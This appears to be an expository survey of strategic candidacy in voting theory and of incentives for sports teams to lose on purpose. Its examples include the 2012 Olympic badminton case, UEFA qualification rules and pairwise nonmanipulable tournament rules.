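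The result also follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *Strategic candidacy, monotonicity, and strategy-proofness* (2005) shows that any rule satisfying unanimity and candidate stability is strategyproof. Part of the connection is that swapping two candidates on a ballot can change the result only if one of them is the current winner. Suppose x wins and a voter swaps two other candidates, c and d. Without c in the race, x wins both before and after the swap, so the winner in the full field after the swap must be x or c. Without d, the same reasoning leaves only x or d, so the winner is still x.

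### Candidates who vote

In a small committee the candidates may also be voters. Unanimity is then a weak requirement, because two voting candidates never share a favourite. Dutta and colleagues replace it with a version that ignores each losing candidate's preference for herself. They also require that no loser's withdrawal change the winner, whether or not she would gain from it. Under these conditions the dictator must be a voter who is not a candidate, so no rule satisfies them if every voter is a candidate.

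The draft gives an example of a non-dictatorial rule for the case where the only requirement is that no candidate has a reason to withdraw. There are three candidates, who all vote, and one outsider. If two candidates stand, the outsider picks the winner. If all three stand, the outsider sets the order and the candidates vote by successive elimination.

If two candidates have the same second choice, that candidate is the Condorcet winner and is elected, and neither of the two can do better by leaving. Otherwise the candidates' votes form a three-cycle, and the outsider chooses an order that elects her favourite. She would pick the same candidate if one of the losers left, so neither loser gains by leaving.

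### When a Condorcet winner exists

If there is a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet-consistent rule still elects her after a loser withdraws, because she beats every candidate who remains. Lang and colleagues extend this to groups of candidates who enter or leave together. No group can gain while the Condorcet winner is standing, and if she is not standing, she can enter and win.

Candidates are easier to deter from manipulation than voters in that they cannot create a cycle by withdrawing. A withdrawal leaves every contest between the remaining candidates unchanged. In the section on Copeland's rule, by contrast, Voter 3's lie changed the outcome by creating a three-cycle where there had been a Condorcet winner.

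Rules that are not Condorcet-consistent offer no such protection. Brill and Conitzer give an example in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, using plurality voting and three candidates, a, b and c, on a line from left to right. Three voters rank a first, two rank b first and four rank c first, so c wins. If a withdraws, her three voters switch to b, the Condorcet winner, who then beats c by five votes to four.

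With single-peaked preferences, some rules other than majority rule are also immune to strategic candidacy. Samejima (2007), in *Strategic Candidacy and Single‐Peakedness*, shows this for rules that line up the voters' favourites from left to right and elect the one in a fixed position, such as third from the left. The median rule is one of these.

*Stable Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement that applies to all profiles. If *x* would win without *y*, and *x* beats *y* head to head, then *x* should still win when *y* stands, unless another candidate has the same kind of claim. This does not rule out the withdrawal in the three-cycle, because *b* wins without *a*, but *a* beats *b* head to head, so *b* has no claim to win when *a* stands.

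### Sets and lotteries

Eraslan and McLennan (2004), in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, prove a similar impossibility for rules that can select several winners, with voters allowed to be indifferent between candidates. They require that when a candidate who is not the sole winner withdraws, the other winners stay the same. If there are at least three candidates and the rule satisfies a weak form of unanimity, only serial dictatorships meet this requirement. In a serial dictatorship, one voter's favourite wins, and if she has several, a second voter chooses among them, and so on.

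The top cycle violates this condition in the three-cycle. It returns all three candidates when everyone stands, but only b if a withdraws, so c drops out of the winning set as well.

Whether a gains depends on how she compares the two sets. Suppose each winner has an equal chance in the final draw, and a values her own victory at 1, b's at v and c's at 0. Standing is worth (1 + v)/3 to her and withdrawing is worth v, so she withdraws if v is greater than 1/2. The randomized Copeland rule gives these same chances in both cases, so it can reward a candidate for withdrawing even though it is strategyproof for voters.

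### Who wins when candidates choose whether to stand

Almost every rule gives some candidate a reason to withdraw, so it matters which candidates stand. A set of entrants is an equilibrium if no entrant gains by leaving and no absent candidate gains by entering, given what the others do.

Suppose that voters are honest in the three-cycle with the order a, b, c, and that a prefers b to c. In one equilibrium, b and c stand and b wins. Candidate c gains nothing by leaving, and a stays out because entering would elect c. In another equilibrium, a and c stand, and c wins whether or not b enters. The second equilibrium elects the same candidate as the full field, but if all three candidates start in the race, a's withdrawal leads to the first equilibrium.

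Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2002), in *Voting by successive elimination and strategic candidacy*, study which candidates can win in equilibrium when voters are sophisticated. For a fixed field, Jeffrey Banks showed in 1985 that a candidate wins under some order exactly when she belongs to a group that meets three conditions: it contains no cycle, she beats every other member, and every candidate outside it loses to at least one member.

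If candidates choose whether to stand, the condition on outsiders is only that none of them covers every member of the group, where covering a candidate means beating her and everyone she beats. The candidates who satisfy this for some group form the candidate stable set. This set contains the whole uncovered set, since an uncovered candidate can form a group on her own, and it lies within the top cycle. Brill and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a given candidate belongs to the candidate stable set is NP-complete.

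The candidate stable set is only slightly larger than the uncovered set, but the extra members can be Pareto-dominated. The draft gives an example with three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks c, d, a, b.
- Voter 2 ranks d, a, b, c.
- Voter 3 ranks b, c, d, a.

Candidate a can win even though everyone prefers d to a. Suppose that the order is c, a, b, d and that both b and d prefer a to c. If only a, b and c stand, the voters see that b would beat c in the second round but lose to a. The first round is therefore in effect a choice between a and b, and a wins.

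If candidate d entered, she would beat a or b in the last round but lose to c. Because a majority prefers c to d, the voters would keep c in the race and elect c. Candidate d prefers a to c, so she stays out. Candidate b stays in because c would beat a if b left. With a fixed field, sophisticated voters never elect a Pareto-dominated candidate under this procedure.

### Which rules always have an equilibrium

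Successive elimination with sophisticated voters always has an equilibrium. Lang and colleagues asked whether the same is true of other common rules, assuming an odd number of honest voters and a fixed tie-break. They also asked whether there is always a "genuine" equilibrium, meaning one that elects the candidate who would win if every potential candidate ran. The table gives the largest number of potential candidates for which the answer is yes.

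| Rule | Some equilibrium always exists | A genuine equilibrium always exists |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | 3 | 2 |
| Plurality with runoff, single transferable vote | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | 4 | 3 |
| Maximin, uncovered set | 4 | 3 |
| Top cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Copeland | Any number | Any number |

Veto elects the candidate ranked last by the fewest voters, and single transferable vote repeatedly removes the candidate ranked first by the fewest voters. For the top cycle and the uncovered set, the tie-break picks one winner from the set.

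Lang and colleagues found a profile with 13 voters and four candidates in which, under plurality, some candidate gains by entering or leaving, whoever stands. They also proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule has an equilibrium with four candidates, by checking each of the four possible types of tournament. For the top cycle with six candidates, they relied on a computer search, which found no counterexample but did not produce a human-readable proof.

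To prove this for Copeland's rule, let c be the winner when everyone stands, and let the entrants be c and the q candidates she beats. Among these entrants c is the Condorcet winner, so nobody gains by leaving. If a candidate z who beats c also enters, c still has q points. In the full field, nobody has more than q points, and anyone else with exactly q loses the tie-break to c. No candidate can score more in this smaller field than in the full one, so c still wins.

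Copeland's rule is still not candidate stable, because the equilibrium usually leaves out some potential candidates. The candidates may also fail to reach it. If the tie-break favours c, the three-cycle works as it does under successive elimination, and a's withdrawal from the full field leads to an equilibrium in which b wins.

Groups of candidates can upset even these equilibria. Suppose that in the three-cycle a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. If a and c stand, c wins. But if a leaves and b enters, b wins, which both a and b prefer. The same kind of swap upsets the other two pairs. Lang and colleagues use this example to show that a rule cannot guarantee an equilibrium safe from group deviations if it follows the majority between two candidates and ignores candidates whom everyone ranks last.

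### When voters are strategic too

Brill and Conitzer let both voters and candidates act strategically. They consider single-peaked preferences for both groups, and voting rules, such as plurality, that elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. They ask when the Condorcet winner is certain to be elected.

When voters are honest, the Condorcet winner can lose even if no candidate can gain by withdrawing alone. Suppose five candidates stand on a line from a to e, and 11 voters rank a first while each of the other candidates has three first-place votes. Under plurality a wins, although b is the Condorcet winner. Only a could change the result by withdrawing alone, and she has no reason to. But if c, d and e withdraw together, their voters move to b, who wins by 12 votes to 11. Brill and Conitzer prove that if no group of candidates can gain in this way, the Condorcet winner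 always wins.

The Condorcet winner also wins if no group of voters can gain by changing their ballots together. If anyone else won, the majority who prefer her to that winner could elect her by all ranking her first. She can lose, however, when voters act strategically but individually. Suppose three voters have different favourites, a, b and c, and b is in the middle, which makes her the Condorcet winner. If all three rank c first whenever c stands, no voter can change the result alone, and no group of candidates can gain either. Candidate b then loses, although she would have won if voters were honest and no group of candidates could gain.

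### Parties that choose nominees

Lang and colleagues distinguish these games from strategic nomination, where each party decides which of its potential candidates will stand. A party can replace a nominee as well as withdraw one, which can remove the equilibrium. Suppose party X can nominate x₁ or x₂ and party Y can nominate y₁ or y₂, with these results:

- x₁ beats y₁.
- y₁ beats x₂.
- x₂ beats y₂.
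- y₂ beats x₁.

Whichever candidates the two parties nominate, the losing party can win by switching to its other candidate, so no pair of nominations is stable under any rule that elects the majority winner between two candidates. If the same four people decided for themselves whether to stand, every Condorcet-consistent rule would have an equilibrium. A stable pair of nominations does exist if one potential nominee beats all those of the other party, because her party can nominate her.

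### Withdrawing and losing every contest

Under several tournament rules, a candidate who stands and loses every contest has the same effect as one who withdraws. In successive elimination, she drops out in her first round, and the others continue as if she had never stood. Under Copeland's rule, she gives each rival one extra point, which leaves their order unchanged. The top cycle and the uncovered set exclude her and keep the same members. A team that can lose matches on purpose can therefore get the effect of withdrawing by losing them all.

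Under the randomized Copeland rule, withdrawing and losing to both rivals have different effects. If a withdraws from the three-cycle, b wins for certain, but if a stays and loses to both rivals, b wins with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3.

The difference is larger under rules that use more than the results of pairwise contests. In the plurality example with three, two and four first places, suppose b's two voters prefer c to a. Then a loses to both rivals, yet her presence makes c win instead of b. The same can happen under Borda's rule. If three voters rank x over y over z and two rank y over z over x, then z loses both contests, but y wins by seven points to six. Without z, x wins by three to two.

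Under maximin, even a candidate who loses every contest can be elected. Lang and colleagues give a profile with nine voters in which d loses to each of a, b and c by five votes to four. The other three form a cycle in which every contest ends six to three. Each of them has only three supporters in her worst contest, while d has four, so d wins.

If every voter ranks the losing candidate last, nearly all common rules elect the same candidate as they would without her. Veto is an exception because every voter vetoes her, which leaves the other candidates tied.

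Campaign costs can also make candidates prefer withdrawing to losing. In *Strategic Candidacy Games with Lazy Candidates*, Obraztsova, Elkind and colleagues assume that a candidate stays out if her presence would not change the winner. Under plurality, the three-cycle then has no equilibrium. If one candidate stands, the candidate who beats her enters. If two stand, the loser leaves. If all three stand, the candidate who beats the winner head to head leaves, because the result is the same without her.

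## Group stages and qualifying tournaments: teams that lose on purpose

In the women's doubles badminton at the 2012 Olympics, four pairs tried to lose matches. The 16 pairs played in four groups, A to D, and each pair met the other three in its group once. The top two in each group reached the quarter-finals, and from there a single defeat ended a pair's chance of gold. The organisers had set the bracket in advance. One half contained the winners of groups A and B and the runners-up of groups C and D, and the other half contained the remaining four qualifiers.

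One of the favoured pairs then lost a match in group D and came second. In group A, two pairs had each won their first two matches and were certain to advance, so their last match, against each other, decided only which of them came first. The winner might meet the favoured pair from group D in the semi-final, while the loser could not meet them before the final. Both pairs tried to lose. The top seeds lost and came second, which meant that the winner of group C would face them in the quarter-final, so the two leading pairs in group C tried to lose as well.

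An example with invented probabilities shows why second place was attractive. Suppose a pair from group A has an even chance against the favourites from group D, and each of these two pairs beats any other pair with probability 0.8. If the group A pair wins its group, it reaches the final with probability 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 45%, and wins gold with probability 36%. If it comes second, these probabilities rise to 64% and 39%.

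The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs on the charge of "not using one's best efforts to win a match" (quoted in Dagaev and Sonin, 2013, *Winning by Losing*).

### Monotone stages in a tournament that is not monotone

A round robin that ranks teams by wins works like Copeland's rule, so it is monotone and gives no team a reason to lose. A knockout is also monotone, because a team that loses is eliminated.

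Each stage of the badminton tournament was therefore monotone on its own, and the incentive to lose came from combining them. Pairs in the group stage wanted the best position in the bracket, and after the surprise in group D that position went to the runner-up. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) describes the case as a clear violation of monotonicity, which is true of the tournament as a whole.

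This argument assumes that effort does not reduce a player's payoff. Krumer, Megidish and Sela study a round robin with four equally strong players and two identical prizes, in which effort does reduce a player's payoff, whether the player wins or loses. Depending on the results of the first round, a player may do better by losing in the second, even though the tournament has only one stage.

### Three theorems about joined tournaments

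Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proved an impossibility theorem for formats like the one in London, where players compete in two separate round-robin groups and the top two in each group advance. No such format that meets several reasonable conditions can rule out gains from losing on purpose.

Organisers usually reward group winners by matching them with runners-up from other groups, but the reward disappears when a strong team comes second in its group, as happened in the badminton bracket. They could instead draw opponents by lot and ignore the group rankings. Even then, a team already sure of advancing could lose to a weak rival on purpose so that the rival advanced instead of a stronger team.

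Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, allows for more stages. In each stage, players play pairwise matches within groups and qualify according to their rank. They want to get as far as possible. Vong looks for formats in which full effort is an equilibrium and manipulation cannot affect the ranking of the qualifiers in any equilibrium. A format meets both conditions if and only if just the top player qualifies from each group. This result holds even if players have no reason to save effort.

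Such a format works because losing cannot help a player to come first, and no player can influence who qualifies from the other groups. The converse depends on what players know. As Csató explains in *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2022), Vong's proof uses a player who knows that a higher rank would lead to a group where elimination is certain. If the organisers draw the next groups later, players know less about where each rank would lead.

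Vong's condition also has a sporting drawback, because a strong team goes out early if it shares a group with a stronger one or has one bad day. In 2012 it would have eliminated the runners-up of group D, who went on to win the gold medal.

Dagaev and Sonin consider a different structure, in which the same teams play in several tournaments that each offer places in a larger competition. A team needs only one place, so if it earns two, the spare one passes to another team. Their main theorem assumes that:

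- there are at least two round-robin tournaments, each with at least one place to offer;
- there are at least four teams, and more teams than places;
- each tournament ranks a team with a better record of wins and draws above a team with a worse one;
- a rule fixed in advance says which tournament's table each spare place goes to.

For any ranking methods and any rule for filling spare places, there are results under which a team qualifies if it loses a certain match but not if it wins.

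Their simplest example has four teams, A to D, and two qualifying tournaments with one place each. If the same team wins both, the runner-up of Tournament 1 gets the spare place. Suppose A has won Tournament 1, with B second. In Tournament 2, a win earns three points and a draw earns one. C has finished with five points and D with four, while A has four and B has none, with only their match against each other left to play. If B wins, C wins Tournament 2 and qualifies instead of B. If B loses, A wins both tournaments and B gets the spare place.

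Of the three theorems, Pauly's most resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because it shows that several individually reasonable-looking conditions cannot all hold together with honest play. Dagaev and Sonin's theorem has a similar logical form, since it shows that every rule in a large class can be manipulated to a team's benefit. But it has no equivalent of the dictator, and its proof simply constructs results in which a team benefits. Vong's theorem resembles Gibbard–Satterthwaite only in showing that common formats invite manipulation, and it also identifies a usable format that does not. None of the three is a special case of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only manipulation by voters.

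### Lokomotiv Moscow in 2012

Most European countries have one round-robin football league and one knockout cup, and both offer places in competitions run by UEFA, European football's governing body. Dagaev and Sonin give an example from the end of the 2011–12 season in Russia. The top two teams in the league qualified for the Champions League, and the next three for the less valuable Europa League. The cup winner also earned a Europa League place. If the cup winner finished in the top two of the league, that place went to the losing cup finalist. If the cup winner finished third to fifth, the place went to the sixth-placed team in the league.

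With one league match left for each team, Dynamo Moscow and Rubin Kazan were about to play the cup final. Suppose Dynamo won the cup and its last league match, and Rubin drew with CSKA Moscow. The final places and points would then have depended on Lokomotiv Moscow's match against Spartak Moscow. The table leaves out a match between Anzhi and Zenit, which could not affect who qualified.

| Team | If Lokomotiv won | If Lokomotiv lost |
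|---|---|---|
| Zenit | 1st, 85 points | 1st, 85 points |
| Dynamo | 2nd, 74 points | 3rd, 74 points |
| CSKA | 3rd, 74 points | 4th, 74 points |
| Spartak | 4th, 72 points | 2nd, 75 points |
| Anzhi | 5th, 70 points | 5th, 70 points |
| Lokomotiv | 6th, 69 points | 6th, 66 points |
| Rubin | 7th, 66 points | 7th, 66 points |

Lokomotiv would finish sixth whatever it did. A win would take it to only 69 points, and after a defeat it would stay ahead of Rubin because it had won more matches. If Lokomotiv won or drew, Dynamo would finish second and enter the Champions League, and the cup's Europa League place would go to Rubin. If Lokomotiv lost, Spartak would take second place with 75 points, Dynamo would drop to third, and the cup's place would go to Lokomotiv.

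Losing would have guaranteed Lokomotiv a gain, whereas the badminton pairs only improved their chances. Rubin won the cup, so the situation did not arise.

A second theorem by Dagaev and Sonin covers four rules for a system with one league and one cup. The rules fill the place left spare when the cup winner also qualifies through the league, and they can depend on which competition it reached that way. Only the rule that always gives the place to the next team in the league removes every incentive to lose. Under that rule, losing a league match can only move a team further from the spare place, and no team can gain by losing in the cup.

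In *World Cup football and game theory* (2013), Dagaev and Sonin report that 52 of UEFA's 53 member countries had used some version of the flawed rule. In September 2013, six months after their first paper appeared, UEFA announced that from 2015 losing cup finalists would no longer receive a place.

### Comparing runners-up from different groups

Another incentive appears when organisers compare teams that have not played each other. European qualifying for the 2018 World Cup had nine groups of six teams. The group winners qualified, and the eight best runners-up went to play-offs. To compare the runners-up, the organisers ignored each one's matches against the last-placed team in its group.

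Csató (2020), in *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems*, constructs a case in which Bulgaria would rather draw with Luxembourg than win. He uses the real results of the first eight rounds and invents the rest for Bulgaria's group. Runners-up are compared without their matches against the last-placed team in their group. If Bulgaria wins 1–0, it comes second with 18 points and Luxembourg comes last. Bulgaria then loses the six points from its two wins over Luxembourg, and the remaining 12 make it the worst runner-up, so it misses the play-offs. If it draws 1–1, it still comes second, with 16 points, but Luxembourg moves above Belarus. Bulgaria then loses only the three points it took from Belarus and reaches the play-offs with 13.

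The example proves that the flaw exists, but its invented results include a 7–0 win for Belarus over the Netherlands, so it doesn't prove that the flaw matters much. Csató finds the same flaw in nine real qualifying competitions. The flaw disappears if the comparison counts all of a runner-up's matches against lower-placed teams, or none of them. Organisers can also remove it by ignoring matches against a team chosen before the competition starts, such as the one drawn from the weakest group of seeds, because then no result can change which matches count.

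Seeding can also reward losing. In *A paradox of tournament seeding*, Csató slightly alters the results of qualifying for the 2018 World Cup to show how Uruguay, ranked 17th in the world, could gain by losing to Paraguay. Paraguay's extra points keep out Peru, ranked 10th, and without Peru, Uruguay moves from the third group of seeds to the second. At the real tournament, seven of the eight teams in the second group of seeds advanced past the first stage, compared with two of the eight in the third. Csató proposes seeding each qualifier by the highest rating of any team that finished below it in the qualifying tournament.

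### How often losing pays

*Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (Csató, 2022) estimates how often a team could gain by losing in European qualifying for the 2022 World Cup. The top two teams in each of ten groups either qualified or went to the play-offs. Two more play-off places went to the best group winners from an earlier competition, the Nations League, who had finished outside the top two in qualifying. A team in line for one of these places therefore benefited if higher-ranked Nations League group winners finished in the top two. Albania, for instance, had a reason to lose both its matches against Hungary, a higher-ranked Nations League group winner in the same qualifying group.

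Csató simulated the draw and all the matches ten million times, using ratings of the teams' strength. In each run, he checked whether any team that had just missed a Nations League place would have received it by losing heavily to a rival in its own group. In about 1.4% of the runs, at least one would have. Slovenia and Hungary accounted for more than half of these cases. They had only about a 10% chance of being drawn into the same group, but when they were, Slovenia could gain by losing to Hungary 8% of the time.

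These figures count opportunities that can be identified only afterwards, with every other result held fixed. A team would seldom know before a match that losing was the better choice, so the share of tournaments in which a team is actually tempted to lose is probably lower.

Organizers can largely remedy this by drawing certain teams into different groups, where they cannot lose to each other. UEFA already keeps some countries apart for political reasons. When Csató added 14 forbidden pairings to the draw, the share of simulation runs with a profitable defeat fell below 0.013%, while most teams' chances of reaching the World Cup changed by less than half a percentage point.

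### Champions League qualification after 2024

UEFA changed the format of the Champions League for the 2024–25 season. Csató and Ilyin (2025) found in *Misaligned incentives in sports* that the new entry rules could again reward a defeat. Four German clubs qualified through their league, and Germany and Italy each received one extra place for having the best results in Europe the season before. The holder of the Champions League also qualified automatically.

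Their example changes one result from the 2023–24 German season, turning Borussia Dortmund's 3–2 defeat by Hoffenheim into a 4–3 win. Before the last round, RB Leipzig would have been fourth with 64 points, Dortmund fifth with 63 and Eintracht Frankfurt sixth with 46. Frankfurt could not move up or down, and its last match was against Leipzig. Dortmund had also reached the Champions League final, which had not yet been played.

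If Dortmund finished fifth and won the final, it would qualify as the holder, and Germany's extra place would go to Frankfurt. If Dortmund finished fourth and won the final, the spare place would go to the Ukrainian champion, Shakhtar Donetsk. Frankfurt could qualify only if Dortmund stayed fifth, and Frankfurt could ensure that by losing to Leipzig. But Dortmund was already certain to finish fifth, so Frankfurt had nothing to gain by losing.

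The problem arises because UEFA fills the places left by title holders before it awards the extra national places. Csató and Ilyin propose two repairs, one of which is to reverse this order. The spare place would then go to Shakhtar wherever Dortmund finished. Clubs like Young Boys of Switzerland, which was out of the 2024–25 competition with two matches left, would still have a remote incentive to lose. Such a club might gain by losing to an opponent such as Celtic, because a place would open up if Celtic won the whole competition.

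Alternatively, UEFA could give the spare place to the next club in the holder's own league. This would remove the incentive, since clubs from the same country do not meet in the league phase and a team that loses in the knockout rounds is eliminated. It would also give more places to the strongest countries, whose clubs usually win.

The second repair applies the advice that Dagaev and Sonin gave in 2013. Csató and Ilyin list three earlier UEFA rules with the same kind of fault. Two of them took effect in 2015, when the Europa League rule was repaired. They also list a Dutch match from May 2012 in which Heerenveen was better off losing to Feyenoord than drawing.

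### Matches in which both teams gain

At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match of their group in Gijón after Algeria had finished its matches. A West German win by one or two goals would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria. Any other result would eliminate one of the two. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and for the remaining 80 both sides made few serious attempts to attack.

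The two teams gained as a pair by settling for a result that suited both. The rules did not reward either team for conceding, and Csató (2020), in *When neither team wants to win*, points out that neither would have lost anything by scoring another goal. Later sections cover how much a colluding pair can gain when the prize is the tournament title.

The two teams knew for certain which result they needed only because Algeria had already played. Since the 1986 World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, has started the last two matches in each group at the same time, so teams have to guess how the other match will affect the result they need.

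Playing matches simultaneously helps prevent manipulation only if a team's best plan depends on the other result. At the 2014 European handball championship, three of the four teams in each group advanced, and they kept the points from their matches against each other. *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2019) examines the match between Poland and Russia. Poland had lost to Serbia, so after beating Russia it would keep more points if Russia advanced instead of Serbia. If Serbia lost its last match, a Polish win by one or two goals would eliminate Serbia, and a win by four or more would eliminate Russia. If Serbia did not lose, the margin made no difference. Poland therefore had no reason to win by more than three, whatever happened in the other match.

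Poland led 23–18 with eight minutes left and won 24–22. Serbia then lost to France and was eliminated. The rules gave Poland a reason to ease off, but the scores do not prove that it did. Csató suggests that teams should carry forward half of all their points, including those won against eliminated teams. In his simulations, this had almost no effect on how well the tournament selected the best teams.

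In a qualifying match for the 2016 European under-17 championship, Greece and Iceland both needed a draw. When comparing runners-up across groups, UEFA ignored matches against the last team in each group. If either side won, the loser would come last, so the win would not count and the winner would be the worst runner-up. With a draw of 2–2 or higher, one of them would qualify as long as France beat Austria in the other match, which kicked off at the same time. UEFA has since changed the rule for that round to count all matches.

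Groups of three make the problem worse, because one team must always sit out the last match. Suppose that two teams advance from the group, and that the idle team has drawn 0–0 with both of the others. If those two now draw 1–1, all three have two points, and the idle team goes out because it has scored no goals. If either wins, the loser goes out instead. FIFA originally planned this format when it decided in 2017 to expand the 2026 World Cup to 48 teams. In response, Guyon's *Risk of Collusion* estimated how often two teams could collude and presented alternative formats.

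FIFA dropped the plan in 2023 in favour of 12 groups of four. The top two in each group advanced, along with the eight best third-placed teams. All the groups were the same size and all matches counted, so the tournament avoided the incentive in the Bulgarian example. But it did not meet Vong's condition, since at least two teams advanced from every group. The groups also finished on different days, so teams in the later ones had a better idea of how many points they would need to advance in third place. Two teams with three points each could draw their last match to reach four, which would usually be enough for both to advance, even though the other match in their group was played at the same time.

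## The Altman–Procaccia–Tennenholtz rule: pairs that fix a match when no chance is used

At Gijón, two teams settled for a result that sent both of them through. Only one player can win a title, but two players may still collude if they do not mind which of them wins it. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested whether Soviet chess players did this in international round-robin tournaments between 1940 and 1978. The results were consistent with Soviet players deliberately drawing with one another and saving their effort for foreign opponents. In simulations of the period's five most important tournaments, Soviet players had a 60% chance of winning all five if they colluded and a 25% chance if they did not.

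Altman and colleagues study a simpler model, without draws or effort, in which a single-winner rule picks the champion. Two teams gain if reversing the result of their match gives one of them a title that neither would otherwise have won.

### Pairwise nonmanipulability

A rule is pairwise nonmanipulable if, for every tournament and every two teams x and y, reversing the match between x and y never changes whether the champion is one of the two. The reversal may still move the title between x and y, or from one outsider to another. Reversals that lose the pair the title are ruled out too, because the pair could then gain the title in the reversed tournament by switching the match back.

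Only a rule that always picks the same team satisfies the stronger condition that reversing a match never changes the champion if at least one of the two teams is not the champion. Every match includes such a team, since two teams cannot both be champion, so the condition forbids any reversal from changing the champion.

Monotonicity does not imply pairwise nonmanipulability. Copeland's rule is monotonic, but a pair can manipulate it, as the next proof shows. Pairwise nonmanipulability does not imply monotonicity either, as the earlier two-team rule that gives the title to the loser shows. Larger examples are easy to make by taking any pairwise nonmanipulable rule whose champion depends on the results and reversing every result before applying it. Pairs still cannot gain, but a team that needed to win a match to become champion now needs to lose it.

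### The conflict with Condorcet-consistency

With three or more teams, no Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule is pairwise nonmanipulable. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and all three beat every other team. The rule picks one champion, so at least two of the three miss out, say a and b. If a loses to b on purpose, b has beaten everyone, so the rule must make b champion, and the pair gains. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

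Monotonicity does not prevent this, because a throws the match for b's benefit and not its own.

Altman and colleagues conclude that any "reasonable" way of choosing a sports champion is open to match fixing. *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (Altman and Kleinberg, 2010) extends this result to rules that use chance.

### Why three teams are too few

Altman and colleagues then replace Condorcet-consistency with the much weaker condition of non-imposition, which requires only that each team be champion in some tournament. With exactly three teams, even this condition is incompatible with pairwise nonmanipulability.

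With only three teams, the title enters or leaves a pair only when the third team loses or gains it. Whether a team is champion therefore cannot depend on the match between the other two. If a is champion in some tournament T, then a is still champion when the result between b and c is reversed. The next step of the proof uses the opposite tournament, in which all three results are reversed.

If a is champion there too, then a is champion whenever both of its matches end as in T or both end the other way. In every other tournament, exactly one of a's matches differs from T, so reversing a's match with c gives a tournament where a is champion. That match cannot affect whether b is champion, so b can never be champion.

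If another team is champion in the opposite tournament, we can call it b. The table shows what follows.

| Matches reversed from T | Champion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | Assumption |
| b–c | a | This match cannot affect a |
| All three | b | Assumption |
| a–b and b–c | b | The a–c match cannot affect b |
| a–c | c | See below |
| a–b and a–c | c | See below |
| a–b | Nobody | See below |

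Team c must be champion in some tournament, and the a–b match cannot affect whether it is, so c must win the two tournaments marked c in the table, the only ones left. Suppose that only the a–b match in T is reversed. Team a cannot be champion, because reversing b–c as well gives a tournament that b wins. Team b cannot be champion, because reversing a–c as well gives one that c wins. Team c cannot be champion either, because it does not win T. The rule therefore cannot pick any champion, which is a contradiction.

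Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Strategyproof Deterministic Lotteries under Broadcast Communication*, had found the same problem in another setting. A group chooses one of its members based on public announcements, and each member wants to be chosen. Altman and Tennenholtz looked for methods in which every member can win but nobody has a reason to prefer making one announcement over another. No such method exists for two or three members, but some exist for four or more. The three-member case is mathematically the same as the three-team case, where the result of b against c corresponds to a's announcement.

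### The recursive rule

For every number of teams except three, Altman and colleagues construct a rule that is monotone, pairwise nonmanipulable and non-imposing. If there is only one team, it is champion. For four, seven, ten and so on, the rule singles out three teams, a, b and c, and looks at a's matches against the other two:

- If a beats both, a is champion.
- If a loses to b but beats c, b is champion.
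- If a beats b but loses to c, c is champion.
- If a loses to both, the organisers remove a, b and c and apply the rule to the remaining teams.

With four teams, only d remains in the last case, so the rule fits in a small table.

| | a beats c | c beats a |
|---|---|---|
| **a beats b** | a | c |
| **b beats a** | b | d |

Reversing a's match with b moves the result up or down a column. In the left column, this switches the winner between a and b, so one of them still wins. In the right column, it switches the winner between c and d, which does not help a or b. Reversing a's match with c moves the result along a row and switches the winner either between a and c or between b and d, neither of which helps a and c as a pair. The other four matches don't affect the winner, so no pair can gain.

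The rule is also monotone, because team a needs to win both of its matches in the table, b and c each need to beat a, and d's own results never matter. With three teams, the bottom right cell would be empty, so the construction fails.

The same checks work for larger numbers of teams. Reversing one of a's two matches can move the title between b or c and one of the remaining teams, but neither team in that match gains or loses it. If the title moves between two of the remaining teams, the smaller rule already ensures that no pair gains.

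For five, eight, eleven teams and so on, the recursion ends with two teams, and the winner of their match is champion. Multiples of three are harder because the recursion would end with three teams, for which no suitable rule exists. Altman and colleagues therefore end it with six, a to f. If a loses to both b and c, the champion is d, e or f. In one version, d is champion if b beats c. If c beats b, the champion is e when a beats d and f when d beats a. No pair can gain, because reversing the result of b against c or a against d never moves the title to or from either team in that match.

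Other rules are possible. With four teams there are 64 tournaments and 4⁶⁴ single-winner rules, far too many to check. But fixing the champion in some tournaments often determines it in others, and Altman and colleagues used this to narrow the search to 2,048 candidates, of which 146 had all three properties.

### Comparison with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Both results ask what is possible if a rule merely lets every alternative win. The answers differ with the number of alternatives.

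| Alternatives that can win | Rules safe from voters | Rules safe from pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Majority vote, among others | Winner of the match, among others |
| Three | Only dictatorships | None, if there are no other teams |
| Four or more | Only dictatorships | The recursive rule, among others |

Altman and Tennenholtz drew the same contrast for their own model, where the impossibility also ends at four.

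The difference arises mainly because the manipulators want different things. A pair in this model cares only whether one of its members is champion, so the rule can let a fixed match move the title from one outsider to another, since the pair gains nothing from it. A voter could gain from a similar change because she may have a preference between any two alternatives.

If teams had such preferences, the recursive rule would fail too. Suppose a beats b and loses to c, making c champion. If a would rather see d win, it can lose to b on purpose. Altman and colleagues point out that if teams may rank the possible champions in any order, only a constant rule is immune to manipulation. If throwing a match ever changed the champion, a team that preferred the new champion would throw it. If every team must rank itself first, some other rules are also immune, such as giving the title to the winner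 of one fixed match.

The recursive rule is also open to manipulation by voters when majority votes take the place of matches. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives:

- Voters 1 and 2 rank b, c, a, d.
- Voter 3 ranks a, b, c, d.

Both b and c beat a by two votes to one, so the rule elects d, whom everyone ranks last. If voter 1 swaps c and a on her ballot, a beats c, and the rule elects b, her favourite.

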